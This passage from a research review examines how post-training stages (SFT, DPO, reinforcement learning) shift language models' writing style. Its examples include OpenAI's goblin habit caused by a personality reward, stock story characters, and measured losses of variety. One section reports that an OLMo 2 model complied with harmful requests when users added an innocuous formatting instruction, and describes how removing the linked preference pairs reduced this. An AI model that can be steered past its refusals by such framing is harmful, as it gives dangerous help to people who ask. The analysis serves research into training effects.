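OpenAI then examined its reinforcement learning rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gap, because the compared answers came from the same task. But the answers with creature words may also have been more playful in other ways, and the percentage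 does not show how much higher they scored.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For a rare word, training therefore multiplied the odds by about the same factor in both contexts, as if the reward had applied to both. The word could still be much rarer without the prompt. For example, it could rise from 2% to 10% of Nerdy answers but from 0.02% to 0.1% of others.

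After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures such as goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with both words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also suspiciously common, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction in full.

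OpenAI attributes the model's habit of mentioning goblins to a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earn a reward mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Developers then reuse the model's answers as SFT examples, and training on those makes goblins even more likely. This would explain why the habit continued after the personality was retired. But OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward or without the SFT examples, so its account does not show how much each contributed.

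The loop also depends on the model writing new answers throughout reinforcement learning. As it mentions goblins more often, more of its answers earn the bonus, which strengthens the habit further. DPO on fixed pairs can't create this loop during a run, because the pairs stay the same however the model changes. A similar loop could still form between models if developers build new preference pairs from an earlier model's answers, a possibility that OpenAI mentions.

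### When a habit leaves its context

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in small models to see when such habits spread. They gave Qwen3-4B the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, added an instruction to always mention a goblin, and had it answer ordinary user requests. They then used SFT to train models on these answers under one system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) and tested the models under other system prompts.

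When the model was trained under a distinctive system prompt, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt. Averaged over three such prompts, the model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", with Qwen3-4B mentioning goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, so training in a context close to this default changes its behaviour in all of them. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their state with no system prompt. Across four trained behaviours, prompts that moved the activations further tended to keep the behaviour more contained, with an average correlation of 0.72 for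 Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

After training under the nerdy prompt, one of the distinctive prompts, the model mentioned goblins at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than elsewhere. This result alone suggests that a reward confined to Nerdy should have had little effect on the rest of ChatGPT. But the habit spread more when the researchers had first taught the model to mention goblins with no system prompt. Later training under distinctive prompts then produced rates of 72.8% in the training context and 68.0% elsewhere. The rate elsewhere was 46.4% after the earlier training alone, so the later training raised it by about 22 points.

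GPT-5.4 may have been in a similar position if its general training data already contained goblins from earlier models. This is a guess, because OpenAI's account covers only GPT-5.5's SFT data. The experiment also used SFT with a goblin in every example, whereas OpenAI's reward acted on a word that was initially rare.

### Habits that pass between generations

Filtering out a word does not necessarily remove the tendency behind it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains of models that train on one another's output. It builds on experiments in which a trait passed from one model to another through unrelated text, even after filtering. In one, a preference for owls passed between models through lists of numbers. These experiments covered only one transfer between models, so they could not show whether a trait persists over many generations. OpenAI's creature filter removes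 the obvious examples but may miss subtler signs of the same playful style.

Model output can also return to training data through the web. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that each model family has its own stock characters, such as Gemini's Aris Thorne and GPT's Elara Voss. Searches found such names in fiction, essays and videos. One pen name with an AI-generated biography had 88 books on Amazon, with Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as recurring protagonists. Developers who collect web text may include these books in training data, though finding the names online does not prove that any model learned them there.

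### Elias and the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) also found stock characters in models' stories and tried to trace them to their source. Hamilton and Mimno gave five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each, to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which alone appeared in 51.2%.

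The researchers chose these words because they were common in the stories, so a high total was expected, and the comparison with other texts is more informative. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels. The names also varied by model. Elias appeared mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT-5.4-Mini's and Elara in Olmo's, while all four models often wrote about lighthouses.

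Only Olmo's training data are public. Hamilton and Mimno used a classifier to find 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, and only 3.8% of them contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. About 70% of the stories with these words came from the SFT data, because it contained far more stories than the other two datasets.

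Frequency alone cannot account for the habit, as the rates of individual words show. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Contemporary novels | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data | Stories Olmo wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 52.7 | 893 |
| mayor | 28 | 27.4 | 272 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

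The three names have the same order of frequency in the training stories and in Olmo's own, which suggests some connection. But "mayor" was nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the training stories, while Olmo used "lighthouse" about seven times as often as "mayor". "Conductor" became rarer. Something besides a word's overall frequency must influence which words a model favours.

Preference training could be that influence. Under the amplification rule with β = 0.1, a feature would rise from 3.8% to 88.3% of stories if raters chose the story containing it in about 63% of otherwise equal comparisons. Nobody has measured whether raters do this. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen response in each preference pair, so the 8.0% figure doesn't show whether lighthouses were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and DPO learns from that difference.

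Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models towards the "safest" stories, though they leave this idea to future work. Many of the stories in Olmo 3's data are fan fiction or contain adult material, and a story about a lighthouse keeper avoids both copyright problems and sexual content. A simpler possibility is that lighthouse stories make up much more than the 3.8% average among responses to open requests. Requests for fan fiction already name the characters, whereas "Write a story" leaves the choice to the model. The lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, but the study did not measure their share for open requests alone.

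### Incidental patterns in supervised data

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models learn accidental patterns within a chunk as well as the intended behaviour. They studied Tülu 3, an open version of Llama 3.1 whose developers released all its post-training data.

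Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested computer code. To find out why, Murray and colleagues used a language model to describe each training prompt and response with ten short attributes. They took the 1,000 response attributes most similar to the unwanted behaviour and counted the features shared by the matching prompts. Elaborate vocabulary accounted for 831 of the 1,000. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset. The model had apparently learned that such words signal a request for code.

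This search shows a correlation, but the researchers tested the cause of another habit. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". Over 100,000 training examples followed this pattern, and 93% of the responses to problems in that format contained the phrase. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of examples with and without it. Models trained without the phrase during SFT never used it, and how often the others used it depended on the mixture. SFT data can therefore produce a verbal habit without any preference for it.

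Other SFT examples were bad data. In one, the prompt asked how to get a child interested in reading, and the response began with the title of an adventure story about a boy called Alex. On some plain questions, the trained model gave similarly literary answers about 8% of the time.

Murray and colleagues followed three habits through the SFT, DPO and final versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, Python code without an introduction, and a particular solution format for mathematics problems with elaborate framing. Each stage after SFT strengthened some habits and weakened others, without a clear pattern, but the habits generally persisted. The researchers suggest that differences between chosen and rejected responses might explain the changes under DPO, but they did not test this.

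### Traces of the raters

Preference data might also carry the raters' own style. In one small experiment, researchers used DPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on choices by people in different countries, using about 600 pairs per country from conversations on neutral topics. They compared 150 answers from the US-trained model with 140 from the UK-trained one on 22 features of style. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. All three differences were under 0.3 standard deviations, and the models did not differ reliably on the other 19 features. A classifier trained on all 22 features identified the source of an answer only 52.7% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

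Even these modest differences may not reflect national taste. With 22 features, about one would pass the usual 95% test by chance. The raters in each country also judged their own conversations, so the two sets of pairs differed in topics and responses as well as raters. With only one model per country, ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the result. Training two models on separate halves of the US data would show how large that variation is.

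### Evidence from retraining

Comparing finished models, as *The Last Fingerprint* does with em dashes, reveals little about what caused their style habits. User complaints are even weaker evidence. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that they cannot isolate a training mechanism, and that a company can replace a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did in September 2026.

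Word counts can rule out an explanation, as Hamilton and Mimno's did for the idea that models just copy common words, but they can't show what causes a habit. OpenAI's audit gives stronger evidence of a cause because it found a reward that favoured the habit. Only retraining with altered data, as in the "I hope it is correct" experiment, directly tests whether particular examples cause a habit.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the closest equivalent for preference pairs, using DPO in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. For each test prompt, Xiao and Aranguri ran the model's answers from before and after DPO through the SFT model and subtracted one set of average internal activations from the other. They did the same with the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. If the two differences point in a similar direction, the pair probably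 pushed the model towards the change in its answers. Unlike a count of chosen responses, this method uses the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, which is what DPO learns from.

Grouping the results revealed two style changes that nobody had specified in advance. After DPO, the model put section titles in bold and gave longer replies to short greetings such as "Hi". The grouping also revealed that the model complied with some harmful requests when the user added an innocuous formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 pairs most closely linked to this behavior, about 8% of the data, and ran DPO again. The rate of harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% after removing 30,000 random pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the linked pairs lowered the rate to 1.7%, but swapping labels on random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so part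 of the drop did not depend on which pairs were swapped.

The researchers did not repeat the test for bold titles or long greetings, because each test requires a full DPO run and they chose to examine one behaviour thoroughly. Similarity is therefore still the only evidence linking those two habits to particular preference pairs.

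## What has been measured at each training stage

The developers of some open models, such as Olmo, publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at the end of each training stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see when the writing changes. For style drift, the most useful comparison is between the checkpoint after SFT and the one after DPO. Many studies examine only a base model and a finished one, so they cannot show which stage caused the change.

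### Four kinds of measure

The oldest method counts grammatical features. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber grouped 67 of them into six dimensions of style, according to which features tend to occur together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories and rare in contracts, for example, so both raise a text's score for narrative. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* uses these scores to test how well a model continues a human text in the same style. On each dimension, the model's departure from human style is

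average of (human second half − model's second half) / standard error of (human second half − human first half)

The division accounts for how much people's style also changes between the start and end of a text, which varies by dimension.

A newer method uses a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts in similar styles get similar lists. A formula called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares two collections of texts, A and B:

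MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If texts have an average similarity of 0.8 within each collection and 0.7 between collections, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. It is zero when the two collections have the same distribution. Researchers usually also report how much the texts in each collection vary, because a model can move away from human style without becoming less varied.

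Researchers can measure variety among repeated samples without any human text. They ask a model for, for example, 16 answers to one prompt, embed each answer, and average the distance between embeddings over all 120 pairs. The embeddings in these studies usually represent meaning, so the average reflects differences in content more than differences in style. Other scores count distinct word sequences or estimate how many substantially different answers the 16 contain.

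The last measure, predictability per token, is the negative of the per-token log-probability used earlier to measure how foreign a dataset is to a model. Lower scores mean more predictable text.

A base model needs a different prompt format from the later checkpoints, so comparing it with the SFT model usually mixes the effect of training with the effect of changing the format. The SFT and DPO models can be compared using the same format, so studies measure the effect of preference fine-tuning more cleanly than that of SFT.

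### Base models compared with finished ones

In the stylistic benchmark, 16 models were given the first 500 words of English texts and continued them. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 differed in style from the human continuation about as much as the second half of a human text differs from the first. Most models shifted towards dense, informational prose and used fewer references that depend on the situation, such as "here" or "later". They matched the human texts' level of narrative fairly well.

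The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, whose scores clustered at extreme values. This looks more like a model doing a different task than one writing in a slightly different style. Tuned models tended to summarise or evaluate the opening, so the researchers had to instruct them to continue it. Comparing GPT-3.5 in completion mode and chat mode is more informative. On the first two dimensions, the chat version's humour, mystery and romance shifted a lot, while its news and academic prose hardly changed. However, the completion version had also been through RLHF, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training either.

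*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compares three continuations of the same human-written opening, one by the original author, one by a base model and one by the finished model from the same family. The openings come from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. The researchers kept only machine continuations within 20% of the human one's length, and they filtered out base-model text that degenerated into repetition or nonsense.

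The first test compares each text with a large collection of writing from before 2023. For each word in the text, it measures the longest sequence starting there that also appears in the collection, then averages the lengths. In all five genres, human continuations had the longest matches, followed by base models and then finished models. The second test uses commercial AI detectors. Pangram, the most accurate of them, flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the finished models'. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%.

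Companies presumably build detectors to recognise the assistants people use, so a detector may not flag text that resembles neither an assistant's writing nor a person's. The detector gap is striking, but it therefore doesn't show that 90% of base-model text reads like human writing. The word-sequence test has the opposite weakness, since a model could score well by repeating stock phrases. Together the two results are good evidence that post-training as a whole moves a model away from human style, but they don't separate the effects of SFT and preference fine-tuning.

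Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, report a similar narrowing in news writing. They parsed opening paragraphs with a formal grammar of English and found that tuned models from around 2024 used a smaller range of constructions than base models from 2023. The range used by *New York Times* journalists hardly changed over the same period. But the two groups of models differ in much more than tuning, and the newer ones also avoided names, dates and measurements, which reduces the range of constructions needed.

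The narrowing seems to begin with the first words of a response. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tracks how many next tokens a model effectively chooses between at each position. In both base and aligned models, this number falls as the response gets longer, because each word limits what can follow. But aligned models already have few options at the start, when base models still have many.

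### Fiction at four checkpoints

The most detailed evidence on style comes from *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model at four stages: base, SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each checkpoint continued 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 stories from a writing workshop and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, sampled five continuations from each, and compared these with the rest of the real story.

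The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*. "Evenness" is how much less the jumps in topic between consecutive sentences vary in size than they do in the human text.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human style (MMD²) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Evenness of topic jumps (human = 0%) | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
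| Variation among continuations of one opening (base = 1) | 1 | 0.83 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

SFT and DPO both moved the model away from human style, and the final stage moved it no further. The base model's distance from human style was low partly because its own style varied so widely, six times as much as that of the human stories, that it overlapped with theirs. SFT reduced this variation to slightly below the human level, which on its own might count as an improvement. DPO then reduced it to about half the human level.

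The stages contribute differently in the last row, which shows how much the continuations varied when a checkpoint continued the same opening several times. SFT reduced this variation only modestly, and DPO cut it by about half. DPO mainly made repeated continuations of the same story more alike, whereas SFT's main effect was to increase the similarity between different stories. The change of prompt format may account for some of the SFT effect, but it can't explain the DPO effect, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints both used the chat format.

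The writing also became less emotional. A classifier labelled about 20% of the human sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. For surprise or curiosity, the shares were 21%, 33% and 13%, and for neutral sentences they were 29%, 13% and 45%. The final model was therefore closer to human levels than the base model on conflict (about 12 percentage points too low, compared with 27 too high) and on surprise or curiosity (8 too low, compared with 12 too high). The base model had 16 points too few neutral sentences, and the final model had 16 too many. These figures do not support Li and colleagues' statement that the final model ended up further from human levels than the base model, this time by being too muted.

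This affects their argument against a more favourable interpretation, that post-training removes melodrama and steadies the prose as a good editor would. They reply that an editor would not overshoot, and that the model's writing differs most from the fiction in *The New Yorker*, which is heavily edited. The second reply is stronger. On emotion, though, the editor interpretation remains fairly plausible, especially in the three other model families they tested. In those families, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 55–68% in the base models to 33–39% in the tuned ones, compared with 41% in the human stories.

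The final model's style also varied little with the kind of story it was continuing. The largest style distance between any two of the human collections was 0.61, while the largest between the model's continuations of them was 0.01. The style measure could barely separate the model's endings, even for sources that a reader could easily tell apart, such as the *New Yorker* and StoryStar. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they noticed this similarity. The networks that produce the embeddings learned mostly from web prose, which may exaggerate the distance to literary fiction.

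### Predictability depends on the reader

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how predictable stories become at each stage. They used two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and collected 1,389 very short stories from ten prompts. Every checkpoint received the same plain-text prompts, without a chat template. This removes the usual difference in format between checkpoints, but it also means the tuned models were tested in a format not used in their fine-tuning.

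In the first measurement, each family's base model scored how surprising the other family's stories were per token. The scoring model had no training in common with the model that wrote them. Compared with stories from the base model of the same family, OLMo-2's were 9.2% less surprising after SFT and 7.0% less after DPO. Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising after SFT and 24.0% less after DPO. By this measure, SFT caused the whole change, and DPO reversed a little of it.

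The result was different when each family's own finished model scored the stories. The score was the finished model's surprisal on a story minus the base model's, so a negative score means the finished model assigns the story a higher probability than the base model does. OLMo-2's scores were +0.434 for base stories, −0.121 after SFT and −0.567 after DPO. Zephyr's were +0.243, −0.139 and −0.325. The order of the three stages was the same for all ten prompts.

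These results are partly circular, because models predict their own writing well. Zephyr's finished model is its DPO model, so it was scoring its own stories. OLMo-2's finished model is a separate checkpoint, but it came directly from the DPO model and writes almost the same way. Still, the scores show that DPO kept changing the stories after their general predictability had stopped rising, which a study using only an outside model would have missed.

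### Variety across the stages

Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 were at 13 checkpoints. Its developers trained three lines of models from one base. The Think models were trained to reason step by step before answering, using 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider range of models. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to fiction, and scored only the final answers, not the reasoning.

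The table shows how the average distance in meaning between answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models end up with almost the same amount of variety, but DPO appears to remove little from Think and much more from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to Think having little variety left when DPO began. That doesn't explain all of it, because DPO removed about a tenth of the variety Think still had, compared with more than a third for Instruct. The preference data also differed. Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs that GPT models had judged.

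Olmo's developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, when it had already lost 62% of its variety. Instruct's 38% loss therefore reflects two rounds of SFT, the second of which restored some variety. This supports the view that SFT makes a model about as varied as its data. It also means that SFT on broad data alone, starting from the base model, might have reduced variety by less than 38%.

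Variety of wording often moved in the opposite direction to variety of meaning. On creative writing, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished models wrote much the same story in many different wordings. The base model's very low score for word sequences may be partly due to the sampling temperature of 0.6, at which base models tend to repeat themselves.

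Turning off the Think models' reasoning made their answers worse but did not restore variety, except slightly in fiction. The loss comes from what the models learned rather than from reasoning before they answer.

An earlier OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters shows a steadier decline in variety. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) fed ten responses to the same prompt, in sequence, to a separate base model. If the responses are alike, the earlier ones help that model predict the last. The score is the last response's remaining unpredictability, multiplied by a term that is low for incoherent text, so that random words do not count as variety. On one set of everyday requests, the score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. On a second set, chosen to allow many different answers, the scores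 at the same stages were 0.481, 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303.

SFT does not always reduce diversity the most. For the first generation of OLMo, *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SFT had almost no effect on any measure of diversity, while DPO on UltraFeedback reduced the variety of sentence structures and increased the variety of words. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the SFT data explains the difference from Olmo 3. The two results also use different measures, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

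### What the models gained

Preference fine-tuning is partly meant to reduce variety by removing wrong answers. A base model that solves a mathematics problem correctly half the time, for example, gives varied answers because many are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On tasks with checkable formatting instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics. It was 38% and under 10% on two sets of programming problems, where most of the lost variety came from wrong answers.

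Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 56% in the base model to 93% in the Think model and 80% in the Instruct model. The narrowing also makes it less useful to run a model many times and take the most common answer. Doing this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, since the Think model's 16 answers were nearly the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method made every model's results worse, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception.

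The trade-off between variety and quality is sharpest in creative writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove. Out of 16 stories, the base model wrote the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct ones, and the finished Think and Instruct models wrote about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons, which is unsurprising because their training didn't reward good stories.

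The 97% win rate shows progress, but it overstates what preference fine-tuning achieves because it compares a model that follows a request for a story with one that only continues text. A model trained with SFT alone would probably win most of those comparisons too. The 14-point rise that Chang and colleagues reported for Rufus-Air during preference training better indicates what that stage contributes.

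Both results also depend on AI judges, which have their own stylistic preferences. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their small tuned models which of two texts was more creative, none reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. The models were much more accurate when asked which text was better. A larger judge would not make that mistake, but an AI judge's verdict on creativity is still weak evidence of what readers would enjoy. Because the judge scores stories in pairs, it also cannot detect that a model has written nearly the same story 16 times.

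### Evidence that tuning is not the cause

Base models may already have some of the AI manner. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) counted 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in the output of 13 models and compared the rates with those in human-written training text. The five base models differed from that text by more than 10% on 15 to 20 of the features, and the tuned and commercial models on 18 to 23. In four matched pairs of base and tuned models, the average difference from the human text did not change significantly with tuning (p > 0.25 in each case). Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not make the divergence worse.

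The pairs do not support that conclusion. In three of the four, the average rate relative to human text rose after tuning, by 138%, 174% and 1,194%. These increases are not statistically significant because a few features vary so much that the test could hardly detect anything. In the tuned OLMo model, headings alone account for more than four-fifths of the average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the only pair whose average fell, "delve into" accounts for more than half of the base model's average.

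That base model used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human text did, and post-training cannot have put the phrase there. The model may have picked it up from AI-written pages on the web, or it may use the phrase when writing about the kind of topic in the prompts. Mahapatra makes a similar point about genre. Training text ranges from novels to forum posts, while people mostly ask models for explanations, which contain more headings and fewer semicolons whoever writes them. Studies that have a model continue a human text avoid this genre mismatch, and they still find a large difference between base and tuned models.

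Llama is a different kind of counterexample, because tuning removed its em dashes, a supposed sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* found only four em dashes in 8,186 words of the base model's text, so the true rate could easily be twice or half as high. The tuned rate is more certain, because Meta's tuned models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words. Headings, bullet points and similar formatting also became rarer, falling from 28 instances to five. The human essays in the study averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, though some writers used very few. Tuning therefore moved Llama further from the human average, in the opposite direction to GPT-4.1. This is evidence against the idea that all tuning produces a single AI style, but not against the idea that tuning changes style.

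The strongest evidence that SFT is the main influence concerns opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested them throughout training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. SFT on WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made the same model more supportive. Both times, the model moved towards the most common stance in the data.

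The researchers then applied RLHF, DPO or a related method called SimPO, using UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the further change as minimal, and it was smaller on the whole, but their figures include some sizeable shifts. On climate change, RLHF with UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27, which is more than Alpaca had done on immigration.

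Opinions stayed fairly stable because the chosen and rejected responses usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or manner of writing. Bhatia and colleagues also built pairs whose responses took different stances, and always marked the supportive one as chosen. Training on these pairs with DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way. RLHF barely changed it, probably because it penalizes departures from the reference model. If ordinary preference pairs differ mostly in style, training on them mainly changes style, so stable opinions don't imply a stable style.

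### The share due to preference fine-tuning

For the studies that followed one model through its training stages, the table shows the change during DPO as a rough fraction of the total change from the base model to the end of DPO. It leaves out reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which changed most of these measures only slightly.

| Measure | Model | Share at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from human style (Li and colleagues) | OLMo 32B | 43% |
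| Evenness of topic jumps (Li and colleagues) | OLMo 32B | 50% |
| Variation in style across stories (Li and colleagues) | OLMo 32B | 6% |
| Variation among continuations of one opening (Li and colleagues) | OLMo 32B | about 70% |
| Predictability to an outside model (Nik Khah and Bahreini) | OLMo-2 7B, Zephyr | none |
| Familiarity to the finished model (Nik Khah and Bahreini) | OLMo-2 7B, Zephyr | 45%, 33% |
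| Variety of meaning (Karouzos and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B Think, Instruct | 6%, 38% |
| Variety by remaining surprise (Khoriaty and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B, two prompt sets | 22%, 34% |

The share of the change in a model's writing that comes from preference fine-tuning depends on what is measured. For distance from human style, the measure closest to what people mean by an AI manner, the share is a little under half in the one model with suitable measurements. For variety of meaning, it is usually smaller, between 5% and 40%. The share is largest for variation among continuations of the same opening. All but one of the models belong to the OLMo family, and none is a leading commercial model, so the shares could be quite different in the assistants that most people use.

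Each stage's share of the lost variety also depends on the order of training. DPO removed little variety from Olmo 3's Think model because SFT had already removed most of it. DPO might have accounted for the larger share if it had been applied first, so its low percentage doesn't mean it would remove little variety from a more varied model.

A good deal of the style change attributed to SFT may come indirectly from preference training. The examples that taught Olmo 3 to answer requests came largely from other models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had already been through preference training at OpenAI. A model that learns to copy their answers also copies whatever raters had encouraged in them. In the stage comparisons, this appears as an effect of SFT and can't be separated out. Separating it would require training one copy of a base model on answers written by people and another on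 answers written by AI assistants, then comparing their style before any preference training.

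## Keeping the model close through the choice of data

Developers can limit style drift before training begins, through their choice of who writes the responses and how they pair them.

### SFT on the chosen responses

For public preference datasets, Rafailov and colleagues advise running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes this as an approximation of on-policy training, because after SFT the model could plausibly have written the chosen responses. In its tests on a model that handles images and text, DPO converged slowly on pairs collected for another model family, and running SFT first made the updates more stable. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that DPO may fail when a small model assigns very low probability to a larger model's chosen responses, and that SFT on the easier questions might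 prevent this.

Adding SFT on the same kind of text as the preference pairs before DPO can make a large difference. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports an experiment on a Llama model that had learned to summarise news articles through SFT. After the model went through DPO on pairs of Reddit summaries, an AI judge preferred its Reddit summaries to human ones 67.8% of the time. With a round of SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO, the figure rose to 91.9%. The judge's preference rate for the model's news summaries also rose, from 56.8% to 65.6%.

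This method narrows the gap by moving the model towards the dataset. Suppose a model writes lists in 20% of its answers and the chosen responses contain them 60% of the time. SFT that fits the data well brings the model to about 60% before DPO starts. If DPO then adds a slight preference for lists (a Δ of 0.1 at β = 0.1), the share reaches 80%. Measuring drift from the reference model, which is the model after SFT, captures only 20 of the 60 percentage points by which the share has risen.

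SFT on the chosen responses also does little to make the rejected ones more likely. If other models wrote the rejected responses, DPO still lowers the probability of text that was already unlikely, in a model that SFT has made more confident, so the conditions for the squeezing effect remain. The method suits a developer who wants the style of the chosen responses much better than one who wants only their accuracy.

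### Sampling from the model itself

On-policy data bring the dataset to the model instead. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model, often five.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Run DPO on these pairs.

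Developers can then repeat the process with the newly trained model, so that the data still match its style as it changes. In the most thorough version, online DPO, the model writes new responses at every training step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

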